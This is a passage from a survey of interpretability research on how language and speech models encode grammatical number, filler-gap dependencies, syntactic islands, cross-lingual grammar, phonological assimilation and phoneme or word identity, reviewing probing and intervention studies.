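| Main verb after a relative clause | 64 / 21 | 56 / 26 | 46 / 69 |
| Verb inside a relative clause | 74 / 19 | 110 / 37 | 88 / 96 |

All of these features were stronger on plural nouns. The search found almost no features stronger on singular nouns, apart from one in Llama's word vectors and some in Pythia that appeared only with longer sentences. Solinsky and Pakhomov conclude that the models mark nouns as plural and treat singular as the default. Under this account, removing the plural mark is enough to produce a singular verb. In Pythia, one output feature promotes singular verbs unless a plural subject suppresses it.

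The larger effect of removing the feature fits this account in Pythia and Gemma, but Llama showed the opposite asymmetry. The lack of singular features is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the autoencoder has to represent each vector with only a few features. If two values are opposites, it may save features by treating one as the baseline and using a feature only for the other, even if the model encodes both equally. The BERT results show no evidence of a one-sided code, since Hao and Linzen could reverse number in both directions by changing signs.

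A default singular in one model may be compatible with GPT-2's greater confidence after plural subjects, although the two findings appear to conflict. They concern different models, and if only plural subjects carry an explicit signal, a model could well be more certain of the verb after them.

Pythia also had more than one feature for "plural". One was strongest on words for people and organizations, such as "women" and "companies", and another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks". Before relative clauses, eight features each had a noticeable effect. The shifts from removing them one at a time add up to 360%, so the features must overlap or interact. Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that the autoencoder split some features unnecessarily. In Gemma and Llama, one plural feature dominated in all three sentence types.

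Another of Pythia's features could control the number of the main verb after a relative clause, but Pythia did not normally use it to make that verb agree with its subject. Raising the feature at the last word strongly promoted plural verbs, which on its own would suggest a role in agreement. In ordinary runs, however, the feature followed the number of the noun inside the clause, not that of the main subject.

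### New nouns learned from pictures

Plural nouns usually appear with plural verbs in training text, so language models might learn agreement partly as a collection of familiar pairs, such as "dogs" with "bark", instead of using a general property of nouns. Studdiford and Misra (2026) tested this in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence* with two versions of Qwen3-VL, a model that accepts both images and text. They added two new words, "wug" and "wugs", each as a single token so that the model had no access to the final *s*. They trained only the vectors for these words.

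In one condition, the model learned the words from pictures of one or two imaginary creatures. The captions differed only in the word being learned, as in "Look at the wug" and "Look at the wugs", so the model could tell which word was plural only from the pictures. In the other condition, it learned the words from sentences without pictures, such as "The wug shook its tail" and "The wugs shook their tails". Each condition used 30 examples.

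Studdiford and Misra then tested the words as subjects, with up to three attractors before the verb. After learning from pictures, the 2-billion-parameter version chose the right verb 74.4% of the time. It did worse than with real nouns but better than chance at every number of attractors. With pictures of another creature or of simple pink blobs, accuracy was 67 to 70%. During training, the vector for "wug" had moved towards those of real singular nouns, and the vector for "wugs" towards those of real plurals.

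Memorized pairs can't explain this result, because the model had never seen either word with a verb that revealed its number. The most likely explanation is that the model already associated pictures of several things with plural nouns. It also uses the same vector to predict a word and to represent it as input, so learning to predict "wugs" from a picture of two creatures would also make the word behave like a plural subject.

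Studdiford and Misra also fitted four interventions to sentences with real nouns before adding the new words. All four still shifted the verb when the subject was a new word, and the effects did not differ significantly between words learned from pictures and words learned from text. Two of the methods added a fixed vector just before the verb, which could change the verb regardless of the subject. DAS and attribution patching, which selects influential neurons and swaps their values, are more informative because they use values that the model computed from the new words themselves. Their success suggests that the model processes the new words with the same mechanism as familiar ones.

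### How many units and how many mechanisms

The studies agree that the models carry the subject's number forward to where they predict the verb, and that changing it along the way can change the verb. They disagree on how many units carry it, partly because some counted units and others counted directions. A direction can have a small component in every unit in a layer, so BERT can encode number in eight directions without having eight units dedicated to number. The LSTM's memory gates may also make it easier for one unit to hold a value unchanged over many words.

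Units that matter for one kind of agreement may also matter for others. Kryvosheieva and colleagues studied seven models and compared the 1% of units that responded most to each grammatical contrast. The contrasts included agreement between subjects and verbs, between determiners and nouns ("these keys"), and between pronouns such as "themselves" and the nouns they refer to. Contrasts from different kinds of agreement shared 15 to 23% of these units on average, while agreement and other grammatical contrasts shared 6 to 8%. Random sets would share about 1%. The overlap suggests a partly shared system for agreement, but a unit can respond to two kinds of agreement and be needed for only one.

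How many mechanisms there are also depends on what counts as one. Solinsky and Pakhomov found three routes in Pythia that end in some of the same verb features. When the verb directly follows its subject, grammatical number only passes up through the layers at the subject. When other words intervene, one route carries number straight from the subject to the last word before the verb, and another goes through the word immediately after the subject. GPT-2's two patterns are easier to reconcile with its shared neurons given that a model can reach the same output features by different routes.

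The routes can also interfere with each other. When the main subject is plural, Pythia activates a plural-verb feature on the words that follow, including those inside a relative clause. In "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but this feature makes a plural verb more likely. Removing it from the last word made singular verbs more likely. Some of Pythia's agreement errors therefore seem to arise because it applies the main subject's number to a verb that has a different subject.

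## Questions, relative clauses and other languages

In "I know what she saw", the word "what" is the object of "saw", but it comes at the start of its clause instead of after the verb. Linguists call the displaced word or phrase the filler and the empty place after "saw" the gap. In "It was the boy that the man liked", the filler is "the boy" and the gap is after "liked". A sentence with a filler can end at the verb, but "I know that she saw" has no filler and needs an object such as "him".

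In most linguistic theories, questions, relative clauses and similar constructions share this dependency. A language model could instead learn a separate mechanism for each sentence type. To test this, experimenters learn an intervention from one construction and apply it to another. If the model processes both in the same way, the intervention should work on the second construction too.

### Seven English constructions

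In 2025, Boguraev and colleagues ran this test on Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They paired each of seven constructions with a similar sentence without a gap. The last column shows how often each construction occurred in 16,622 sentences of English web text.

| Construction | With a gap | Without a gap | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question after "know" | I know who the man liked. | I know that the man liked him | 308 (with the next row) |
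| Question after "wonder" | I wonder who the man liked. | I wonder if the man liked him | |
| Direct question | Who did the man like? | Did the man like him | 82 |
| Relative clause | The boy who the man liked was | The boy and the man liked him | 504 |
| Cleft | It was the boy that the man liked. | It was clear that the man liked the boy | 20 |
| Pseudo-cleft | Who the man liked was | That the man liked it | 6 |
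| Topicalization | Actually, the boy the man liked. | Actually, the man liked the boy | 6 |

They used DAS to learn a direction at each layer and word position from six of the constructions, then swapped values along it in the seventh. They also applied the directions to two control tasks. One was subject-verb agreement over a similar distance, as in "The boys that the man liked are". The other compared verbs like "ran", which can end a sentence, with verbs like "liked", which need an object. This second control has the same possible outputs as many of the filler-gap sentences but no filler, so it would expose a direction that only makes a full stop more likely.

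In all three models, transfer to the held-out construction was significantly stronger than transfer to either control at every word position. The constructions seem to have more in common by the end of the sentence than at the start. In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the regression estimates imply an average log odds-ratio at the filler of about 2.6 for constructions included in training and 1.3 for held-out ones. At the verb before the gap, the averages were 9.3 and 8.8, not a significant difference.

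Animacy mattered more at the verb. Half of the sentences had people as fillers ("who") and half had things ("what"). When the training and test sentences matched in animacy, the score at the verb was about 4.3 higher, which multiplies the odds by about 70. Animacy has no such role in standard accounts of English filler-gap constructions. But the sentences about people called for the pronoun "him" and those about things called for "it", so the directions may have been partly tied to particular words.

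Boguraev and colleagues also trained directions on one construction at a time. These directions tended to transfer better to rare constructions than to frequent ones. Directions trained on frequent constructions also tended, more weakly, to transfer better to others. The researchers suggest that pseudo-clefts are too rare for a model to develop a separate mechanism for them, so it uses the one it learned for questions. Two constructions do not fit this pattern. Relative clauses are the most frequent, but directions trained on them transferred poorly to others, and topicalization is rare but received little transfer. The researchers point out that both differ grammatically from most of the other constructions. The role of frequency remains uncertain because the study covered only seven constructions and the explanation was proposed only after the results were known.

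Transfer was weak across clause boundaries. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", the filler belongs to the second clause. Directions learned from one-clause sentences worked up to "nurse", before any sign of a second clause. Their effect dropped at "said", stayed low for the next few words and recovered at "liked". The model may handle longer dependencies differently. The drop could also occur because the verb in the training sentences was the last word before the prediction, so its state determined the output directly, whereas at "said" the model still has to carry the information forward.

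There is separate evidence that models distinguish types of clause. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) used a probe that estimates the distance between words in the dependency tree. In 13 models, the estimated distance between the second subject and its verb was shortest in "What did she think he ate?", longer in "What did she see him eat?" and longest in "What did she expect him to eat?", although the true distance is one in all three. Replacing only the main verb's state with one from another sentence type also shifted the estimates, even though the words stayed the same. Chen and Chin leave open whether the models' predictions depend on these distances.

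### The same attention heads

A direction learned by DAS may work only for sentences like those it was trained on. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (Kumon and Yanaka, 2026) tested this with the same seven constructions, more varied sentences and several possible output words. The DAS directions lost much of their effect when the test sentences used new vocabulary and a new template. This weakens the 2025 result of Boguraev and colleagues, who trained and tested on the same templates with much the same words.

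Kumon and Yanaka therefore turned to ordinary activation patching, which needs no training and gave consistent results on familiar and new sentences. In Pythia 1B, three attention heads, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9, carried most of the information from the filler to the final verb in all seven constructions. They found the same three heads in 20 naturally occurring sentences. Sentences about capital cities, such as "Paris is the capital of", showed a different pattern.

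They also looked for a shared mechanism behind "any" and "ever", which are acceptable after negation and in questions, conditionals and several other contexts. The important components varied across eight such contexts. This makes the filler-gap result more convincing, since the method does not always find a common mechanism where linguists have proposed one.

Sharing heads is weaker evidence of a common mechanism than sharing a direction, because one head can carry several signals. Still, the three heads clearly matter for grammar. When Kumon and Yanaka multiplied their output by up to 1.5, accuracy on BLiMP's filler-gap sentences rose or stayed the same. Accuracy also rose for agreement across an intervening phrase, so these heads may track relations between distant words more generally.

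Studies of training give mixed evidence about the role of frequency. Patching effects for embedded questions in Pythia 1B were close to their final strength by step 4,000, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs at step 10,000. Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, used DAS on a small model trained on about 100 million words, roughly what an English-speaking child hears by the age of 12. Directions learned from topicalization scored 7.8 on direct questions, while those learned from questions scored 6.2 on topicalization. The second score should have been higher if rare constructions such as topicalization relied on mechanisms learned for frequent ones such as questions. Both scores were lower than when directions were tested on the construction they were learned from (10.6 for questions and 9.8 for topicalization), so the two constructions only partly shared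 a mechanism in this model. The asymmetry in transfer disappeared with further training.

### Syntactic islands

Some phrases, which linguists call islands, seem to block a gap. For example, "I know what she hates art and loves" sounds wrong, although its meaning is clear. A classic rule forbids a gap in only one of two phrases joined by "and", but most people accept "I know what she looked down and saw", which breaks the rule.

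Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, compared 25 language models with human ratings of 33 such phrases. They measured how strongly "what", as opposed to "that", leads a model to expect a gap:

licensing = [*S*(object | what) − *S*(object | that)] − [*S*(gap | what) − *S*(gap | that)],

where *S* is surprisal, the negative log-probability of the next word. "Object" stands for a continuation such as "it", and "gap" for a full stop. The score is high if "what" makes an object more surprising and a full stop less so.

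| "I know what she …" | Human rating (1–7) | GPT-2 licensing | Qwen2 0.5B licensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| looked down and saw | 6.29 | 6.75 | 4.90 |
| drove to the market and bought | 5.24 | 4.29 | 4.66 |
| cooked dinner and read | 2.76 | 0.51 | 1.17 |
| baked cookies and won | 2.16 | 0.83 | 0.08 |

These four examples come from a set that Boguraev and Mahowald chose because people and models agreed on them. Across all 33 phrases, the correlation between licensing and human ratings ranged from 0.54 to 0.80, depending on the model.

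They then used DAS to learn directions from simple questions such as "I saw what she got" and applied them to the joined phrases in GPT-2, Pythia 410M and Qwen2 0.5B. The directions had strong effects on phrases in which the model readily accepted a gap and weaker effects on the others. The models therefore seem to use the ordinary filler-gap mechanism for these sentences, but the joined phrase can block it to varying degrees.

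To find what blocks the gap, Boguraev and Mahowald used DAS to train new directions on pairs of clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable phrases. Swapping the value along a direction from "looked down and saw" into "baked cookies and won" made the model more likely to end the second sentence with a gap. The directions also placed intermediate phrases between the extremes, although they were trained only on the extremes. This is good evidence that the models represent acceptability as a matter of degree.

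It is less clear what property these directions encode. The swaps had some effect as early as the first verb, before the model had read "and". The acceptable phrases tend to begin with verbs of movement or posture, and the unacceptable ones with a verb and its object. A simple classifier using static word vectors for the first phrase could separate all 16 training phrases. Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that a surface difference like this could explain the directions.

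They propose that GPT-2 distinguishes two senses of "and", one that links steps in a single event and one that lists things. When they projected 100,000 short passages from old books onto one of the directions, "crept up and stolen" fell near the acceptable end and "meat and bread" near the other. But "walking back and forth" and "far and wide" also fell near the acceptable end, though neither links two steps in an event. The direction may partly reflect whether a word like "up" or "back" comes before "and".

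### Fifteen languages

If a model's grammar is general enough, an intervention learned in one language might work in another. In 2026, Boguraev and colleagues tested this in mGPT, Tiny Aya and two sizes of Llama 3.2, which have 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. They covered 15 languages in total, studying number agreement in 12, the choice between pronouns like "he" and "she" in 13, and filler-gap questions in seven. For example, they learned a direction from "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are" and tried to use it to switch Italian "è" (is) to "sono" (are).

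They compared transfer between languages with two controls. The random-label control replaced the correct outputs with unrelated words, as in CausalGym. The other control applied each direction to a different phenomenon, for instance using a number direction on pronoun gender. Transfer between languages was significantly stronger than in either control for every model, phenomenon and word position.

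Boguraev and colleagues compared languages using a database of syntactic features and found that greater syntactic distance predicted weaker transfer at every position for all three phenomena. Belonging to the same family, such as Romance or Slavic, had a less consistent effect. The researchers expected smaller models to share more mechanisms across languages, because they have less room for separate ones, but found no significant main effect of model size. This was a weak test because it compared only four models, which also differed in training data.

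The amount of training data in each language, which could be estimated only for mGPT, predicted transfer poorly for number agreement and filler-gap questions. For pronoun gender, however, languages with more data showed more transfer to and from other languages, with correlations of 0.63 and 0.77.

### Translations, templates or grammar

A direction could also transfer between languages because the templates often contained equivalent words, such as English "men" and Italian "uomini". If a multilingual model gives translations similar vectors, a direction tied to particular English words may work in Italian without encoding any general grammatical property.

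Boguraev and colleagues addressed this with a new-label control, which keeps the sentences but changes the output words. They trained number directions on "is" and "are" and tested them on "has" and "have". In filler-gap sentences, they replaced the full stop with a comma. Number directions still transferred far better than in either of the other controls. Filler-gap directions outperformed the other-phenomenon control everywhere, but they were significantly better than the random-label control in only four of 12 comparisons, three of them at the verb. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this partly to the small number of languages. They could not run the test for pronoun gender because most languages have no suitable alternatives to "he" and "she".

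Even the clear result for number rules out only part of the rival explanation. The control shows that the direction is not tied to the words "is" and "are", but it does not test sentences with new nouns. Kumon and Yanaka also changed the input vocabulary and the templates, and DAS directions did badly in English under those changes. The change from a full stop to a comma is also modest, so a direction that favoured punctuation in general would pass the test.

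Boguraev and colleagues also argue that translation alone would not produce stronger transfer between languages with similar syntax. But such languages also share more cognates and tokens, and the study was too small to separate these influences. Shared tokens cannot be the whole explanation, because directions also transferred between languages with different scripts.

Without using DAS, Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units that respond most to subject-verb agreement in 57 languages and found more overlap between languages with similar structure. This supports the link with syntactic similarity, although languages may share units without sharing a mechanism.

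In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders to look for features shared across languages. They studied 23 languages in Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model, and Llama 3 8B, whose training text was over 90% English. For each language, they trained probes on ordinary annotated sentences to detect properties such as number, gender and tense, then found the 32 autoencoder features that most influenced each probe. Up to half of these features were the same across languages. One was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

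Removing every feature shared by at least two languages reduced the average accuracy of Llama's probes to 61%, which the paper describes as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of these features reduced it almost as much, to 64%. This shows that the probes rely on shared features, but it doesn't show that the model does.

Brinkmann and colleagues tested the effect on Llama's own output by setting a single shared feature to an unusually high or low value while the model translated between English, French, German and Turkish. This was often enough to change the tense, number or gender of the translation, and it rarely changed the other properties. For some properties, one feature was often not enough, and some edits produced nonsense. The values often had to lie outside the model's normal range, so the edits show what these features can do more clearly than what they do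 in ordinary translation. Some features that strongly affected a probe had little effect on the text that Llama wrote.

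## Speech recognizers and self-supervised speech models

Text models receive sentences already divided into words. A speech recognizer has to find the words in a continuous signal, so experimenters can also ask whether it uses units of sound such as phonemes.

A conventional recognizer combined a pronunciation dictionary with an acoustic model, which estimated the phonemes in each stretch of audio, and a language model, which estimated which words were likely to follow one another. Engineers trained the two models separately. End-to-end training replaced all three components with one network. Belinkov, Ali and Glass (2019), in *Analyzing Phonetic and Graphemic Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition*, point out that such a network is conceptually simpler but more opaque, because it is unclear what each part does.

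Many end-to-end recognizers use a training method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For each short slice of audio, or frame, the network gives a probability to every letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. Merging repeated symbols and then deleting the blanks turns a sequence of frames into text. Over three frames, for example, five sequences produce "at": "aat", "att", "at–", "a–t" and "–at", where the dash is a blank. The probability of a transcript is the sum over all the sequences π that produce it:

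*p*(transcript | audio) = Σ_π Π_t *p*_t(π_t),

where *p*_t(π_t) is the probability of the sequence's symbol at frame *t*. Training increases this sum for the correct transcript. Nobody has to mark where each letter occurs in the audio.

Most of the experiments below use one of three networks:

- **Wav2Vec 2.0** fills in masked audio by picking out the correct compressed version of the missing frames from a set of distractors.
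- **HuBERT** also fills in masked audio, but its targets come from an algorithm that sorts individual frames into clusters, and the network predicts the cluster of each masked frame.
- **Whisper** learns from a large collection of recordings paired with text. An encoder processes the audio, and a decoder writes the transcript one token at a time.

Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT are self-supervised, which means their initial training needs no human labels. Developers can then turn them into recognizers by training them further on transcribed speech.

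### What probes find

Belinkov and Glass (2017), in *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, hypothesized that end-to-end recognizers "need to create and exploit" representations of speech sounds. They probed DeepSpeech2, a recurrent recognizer trained with CTC, for 60 kinds of sound. The probe was right for 33.7% of frames in the best recurrent layer, compared with 7.25% for always guessing the most common sound, and its accuracy fell in the top layers. Sounds were not easier to read from the recurrent layers of the better recognizer. A lighter version of the model got more words wrong (15% against 12%), but the probe was right more often in that version's best recurrent layer (37.8%).

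Later studies found much more linguistic structure. In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) converted the minimal pairs of BLiMP into synthetic speech and probed 16 models. Self-supervised models that had never received text exceeded 90% accuracy on syntax and reached 80 to 90% on word forms, but only about 60% on meaning, with pairs such as "A kettle is used for boiling" and "A hammer is used for boiling". In *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026) found that a single frame can encode features of the previous, current and next sounds, each in its own set of directions. None of these studies tests whether the models use the information they encode.

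### Hearing "thim" and writing "thin"

In fluent speech, English speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan", because the lips close early for the *p*. Linguists call this place assimilation and write the phrase as "clea[m] pan". Nothing in "clean spoon" would cause the same change. Listeners usually perceive the intended word without noticing the *m*. Older recognizers could handle such changes by listing several pronunciations of a word in a dictionary, which end-to-end recognizers don't have.

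Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues (2024), in *Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models*, investigated how Wav2Vec 2.0 deals with assimilation after training on 960 hours of transcribed audiobooks. They used recordings from an earlier experiment with human listeners, in which a speaker had deliberately replaced the consonant completely. The audio at that point therefore gave no hint of the intended sound. The recordings covered 16 words, each in three carrier sentences and three conditions:

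- a following word that could cause the change, as in "clea[m] pan";
- a following word that could not, as in "clea[m] spoon";
- normal pronunciation, as in "clea[n] fork".

The model wrote the intended consonant more often when the next sound could have caused the change, but it also did so in 40% of the cases where the next sound could not. In all three carrier sentences, it transcribed "clea[m] pan" as "clean pan" and "clea[m] spoon" as "clean spoon". It may have written "clean" in this example just because "cleam" is not a word.

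The frequency of word pairs explains part of the result. The model tended to give the intended consonant a higher probability when the pair occurred more often in the transcribed training data (rank correlation 0.40). But it wrote "mad brother" for "ma[b] brother" although "mad brother" never occurred in that data, and it wrote "greak match" in two of three sentences although "great match" occurred about 40 times.

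To prevent the model from just correcting non-words, Pouw and colleagues recorded sentences in which both versions were real words. In "a quick ru[m] picks you up", the speaker could mean "rum" or "run". In "a quick ru[m] does you good", only "rum" is possible, because a *d* does not turn *n* into *m*. The next consonant still had an effect, but the model now usually wrote the word as it sounded. Adding a sentence beforehand that favours "run", "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity", made no difference to the model, although it had influenced human listeners in the original study.

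Pouw and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each pair of consonants, such as *n* and *m*, on a separate collection of speech and applied it across the model's layers at the changed consonant. When the model wrote *n*, the probe detected *m* in the early and middle layers and *n* in the last ones. When the model wrote *m*, the probe detected *m* throughout. The shift from the heard to the intended sound thus happens late, but the probes cannot show what triggers it.

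They used interchange interventions for that. They chose a pair of recordings, "thi[m] packet" and "thi[m] leaflet", which the model had transcribed as "thin packet" and "thim leaflet". They reran the model on "thi[m] leaflet", each time replacing the output of one attention head or MLP layer with its output for "thi[m] packet", and checked whether *m* changed to *n* in the transcription.

In the MLPs of layers 1 to 5, replacing the state for *l* with the state for *p* at the first consonant of the following word was enough to change the transcription to "thin". Swapping a single frame did not work, but swapping the seven frames around the consonant did, and extending the swap to the whole word added nothing. The model was therefore responding to the next consonant rather than the word "packet". From layer 6 onwards, MLP swaps worked only at "thi[m]" itself, presumably because the information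 had already moved there. Two attention heads, one in layer 4 and one in layer 5, seemed to carry this information. Swapping their outputs at "thi[m]" changed the transcription, and so did swapping only their input from the *p* or *l*.

This is direct but narrow evidence that the output depends on an encoded property of a neighbouring sound. When Pouw and colleagues repeated the analysis on several other examples, the MLPs behaved in the same way, but the attention heads involved varied. They also selected examples in which the next word had made a difference. Even with this pair, the model wrote "thim packet" in one of the three carrier sentences and "thin leaf let" in another. The swaps also do not show whether the model treats *p* as a consonant made with the lips. Inserting states for *b* or *m* from other words would help to test that.

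### When the sentence overrides the sound

Wav2Vec 2.0 did not use the meaning of the earlier sentence to choose between "rum" and "run". Other recognizers sometimes replace a clearly spoken word with one that fits the context better. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues synthesized 700 sentences to provoke this error, such as one with "white lice" where "white rice" would make more sense. Whisper wrote the expected word instead of the spoken one in 153 of the 700. Qwen2-Audio, which connects Whisper's encoder to a general language model, did so in 251.

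Glazer and colleagues ran the models on white noise, stored the states, and inserted them into the runs that had gone wrong, one component at a time. The spoken word reappeared in 136 of Whisper's 153 errors and 176 of Qwen2-Audio's 251. Patches in the encoder worked for 130 of the Whisper errors and 171 of the Qwen2-Audio errors, and patches in the decoder worked for 126 and 147. This was unexpected because researchers often assume that the encoder handles sound and the decoder handles context. Linear probes in the last encoder layer also distinguished words from different categories, such as fruit and clothing, with 85.6% average accuracy.

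The result suggests that the expectation of "rice" already influences the encoder. However, white noise disrupts whatever a component encodes, so the experiment does not identify the information responsible for the error. A patch from a recording of "white lice" in a neutral sentence would be more specific. With so many components to try, some patches may also restore the right word by chance. The two models share an encoder, so their results are not independent evidence about encoders in general.

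The same technique localized a different error more narrowly, in which Whisper keeps repeating a phrase. On 102 recordings prone to this error, Glazer and colleagues inserted states from normal recordings into the decoder's cross-attention, through which the decoder receives the encoder's output. Patching layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and intervening on a single head in layer 18 stopped 78%. Patching self-attention or MLP layers had no measurable effect.

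### Changing the language a recognizer detects

Context can also affect individual phonemes across a whole utterance. Yanuka, Giryes and Alper (2026), in *Phonological Interference in Multilingual Speech Models*, studied two multilingual recognizers, POWSM and PhoneticXeus, that output phonetic symbols instead of letters. Because their developers trained them on phoneme transcripts, these models can't show whether phonemes emerge without such training, but they can show what determines which phonemes a model outputs.

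When a speaker switches languages mid-sentence, these models often replace the sounds of one language with those of the other. For instance, the English *r* in "right" may become a French *r* after some French words. In recordings of bilingual speakers, the models missed 75 to 79% of the phonemes found in only one of the two languages that they had recognized when the other language was absent. These figures are for the half of the sentence where the models did worse. They missed far fewer of the phonemes that both languages share.

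Yanuka and colleagues suspected that the models estimate the language from the whole recording and choose phonemes to match. To test this, they averaged each model's states over speech in each of 16 languages. The differences between the 16 averages span 15 directions. For a recording in language A, they then replaced the part of every state that lay in this subspace with the average for language B:

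*h*′ = *h* − *Ph* + *Pc*_B.

Here *c*_B is the average state for language B, and *P* projects obliquely onto the subspace, taking account of the normal variation within each language. They applied the edit in the later layers of the encoder. Before the edit, the models recognized 85 to 91% of phonemes correctly. The table shows how many percentage points the edit took off that share.

| Edit | POWSM, only in A | POWSM, in both | PhoneticXeus, only in A | PhoneticXeus, in both |
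|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards language B | 78 | 23 | 73 | 18 |
| Towards the average of all languages | 42 | 11 | 40 | 9 |
| Random subspace, same size of shift | 3 | 1 | 5–6 | 2 |

Besides removing phonemes, edits towards B added phonemes that occur in B but not in A, at a rate of 7.3 per 100 in POWSM and 4.6 in PhoneticXeus. Edits towards a third language, C, removed just as many of A's distinctive phonemes but added essentially none of B's. Moving the states only along the line between the averages for A and B produced 97% of the phoneme loss.

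It is less certain what the directions encode. A language's average state reflects how often each of its phonemes occurs, as well as any more abstract representation of which language it is. An edit close to the output might therefore make French symbols more likely directly, rather than by changing the model's estimate of the language. The edits also removed about a fifth of the phonemes that both languages share, so they were not fully selective.

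Yanuka and colleagues found further evidence by using the same subspace for a repair. For sentences that switch language, they replaced the subspace coordinates with those the model computed from a two-second window of audio. This reversed 58% of the loss in PhoneticXeus and 36% in POWSM, and changed the error rate on single-language speech by at most 0.35 percentage points.

They also edited a similar subspace in Whisper, which outputs a language tag followed by ordinary text. Moving the encoder's states towards another language raised the probability of that language's tag by 0.20 and shifted the transcript towards that language. Random edits and edits towards a third language did neither.

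### Replacing one phoneme at one position

A language edit changes many phonemes at once. In *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain*, Momeni, Fried and colleagues (2026) tried to replace exactly one. Their model is a small LSTM that repeats words. It is not a recognizer, because it receives words as phoneme symbols rather than audio. But like any model of spoken words, it has to encode the order of phonemes as well as their identity, because words such as "gum" and "mug" contain the same phonemes.

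One part of the network, the encoder, reads the phonemes into a single state *z*, from which the decoder produces the word again. To replace the phoneme at position *p*, Momeni and colleagues edited the state by

*z*′ = *z* + φ(*p*) ⊙ (*x*_new − *x*_old),

where *x*_old and *x*_new are vectors for the two phonemes and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. For example, the edit should turn "ant" into "ast". The vector φ(*p*) depends only on the position, not on the rest of the word.

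Earlier work on recurrent networks proposed that when a network reads a symbol, the direction of the change to its state encodes which symbol it read, and the size of the change encodes the symbol's position. In this account, later symbols produce smaller changes. Momeni and colleagues found that the direction also turns gradually from one position to the next. They compared edits based on both accounts with a version of DAS that gives each position its own subspace. They counted an edit as successful only if the decoder produced the whole target word correctly.

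| Account of position | Real word to made-up word, % | Made-up word to real word, % |
|---|---|---|
| Size and rotation | 72.3 | 92.7 |
| Size only | 63.1 | 90.1 |
| One subspace for every two positions | 17.3 | 22.7 |
| One subspace for each position | 0.0 | 10.2 |

The unedited network could repeat all of these words, so the failures came from the edits. Many of the failures involved sequences of sounds that English does not allow. Excluding made-up words with a three-phoneme sequence absent from the training words raised the success rate from 72% to 87%. How the network encodes a phoneme therefore seems to depend partly on which combinations are normal in English, even though φ does not account for neighbouring phonemes.

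Like a DAS direction, φ is trained on the network's output, so a successful edit alone does not prove that the network normally uses this code. The comparison between accounts is more informative, because the version with rotation did better than the size-only version despite having fewer parameters. But the comparison covers only one small network, which can't do its task of repeating words without phonemes. The study therefore shows how a network can encode the order of phonemes, but doesn't establish whether a speech recognizer has to encode it.

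### Words after subtracting phonemes

A probe may likewise identify the word "cat" in a speech model only because the model encodes the sounds *k*, *a* and *t*. Huo and Dunbar (2026) tested this in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, using the self-supervised versions of HuBERT and Wav2Vec 2.0. They subtracted from each frame's state roughly the average state for its phoneme, a method called residualization. In most layers, a linear probe's accuracy at identifying phonemes fell to about 28%, from 70 to 87% in HuBERT. The 28% is still above the 11.6% expected from always guessing the most common phoneme.

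A linear probe for 8,217 words was much less affected. Its accuracy still peaked at somewhat over 90%, in layers 9 and 10 of HuBERT and layers 7 and 8 of Wav2Vec 2.0. In a stricter test, Huo and Dunbar subtracted the average for each sequence of three phonemes. Accuracy on words of three to six phonemes fell substantially, but in the best layers it stayed well above 50.3%, the accuracy of guessing the most common word for each sequence. These layers must therefore encode more about the word than its nearest sounds.

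The subtraction did not always lower the phoneme probe's accuracy. In HuBERT's last layer before the transformer, it raised accuracy from 46% to 78%. Residualization uses the correct label of every frame, so subtracting a poorly fitted average may add information about the label to the vector instead of removing it. The comparison with three-phoneme guessing makes this less of a concern for the word results, because even perfect knowledge of the sequence would not explain them.

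Huo and Dunbar also gave HuBERT's edited states to an algorithm that looks for words without using labels. It places boundaries where neighbouring frames differ and sorts the resulting segments into clusters. Subtracting phonemes made the clusters more consistent. With previously published settings, the average difference in phonemes between segments in the same cluster fell from 0.508 to 0.463, on a scale where 0 means identical. The score for finding whole words rose only from 0.162 to 0.169. Subtracting three-phoneme sequences made both measures worse, probably because such sequences help locate word boundaries.

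One test uses a probe and the other a word-finding algorithm, neither of which is part of the model. HuBERT itself is trained to predict masked audio. Testing whether it uses word identity to do this would require passing the edited states through the remaining layers and measuring its predictions.

In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) examined how much linguistic detail it takes to tell words apart. They trained a linear projection of Wav2Vec 2.0's states to bring recordings of the same word together and move different words apart. They then took the difference between "daughter" and "daughters", added it to another word such as "lip", and checked how close the result came to "lips". In the projected space, this worked almost as well when the second word was a verb ("own" and "owns"), when the ending sounded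 different, and even for "beside" and "besides", where the *s* is not a plural. Among about 334,000 recorded words, mixing nouns and verbs worsened the average rank of the right answer by 7 places in the projected space, compared with 35 in the original states.

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that recognizing words may not require separate representations of sounds and word forms, which challenges the hypothesis of Belinkov and Glass. But their result comes from a projection that separates words, not from a working recognizer, and they did not test how removing these distinctions affects transcription.

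### Erasing the speaker's gender

Speech models also encode properties that should matter little for transcription, such as the speaker's gender. Krishnan, Abdullah and Klakow (2024), in *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations*, used LEACE to erase gender from every layer of recognizers based on Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT. Unlike Huo and Dunbar, they measured the effect on the models' own output. The table gives word error rates on LibriSpeech, the source of the models' training data, and on TIMIT, which was not used to train them.

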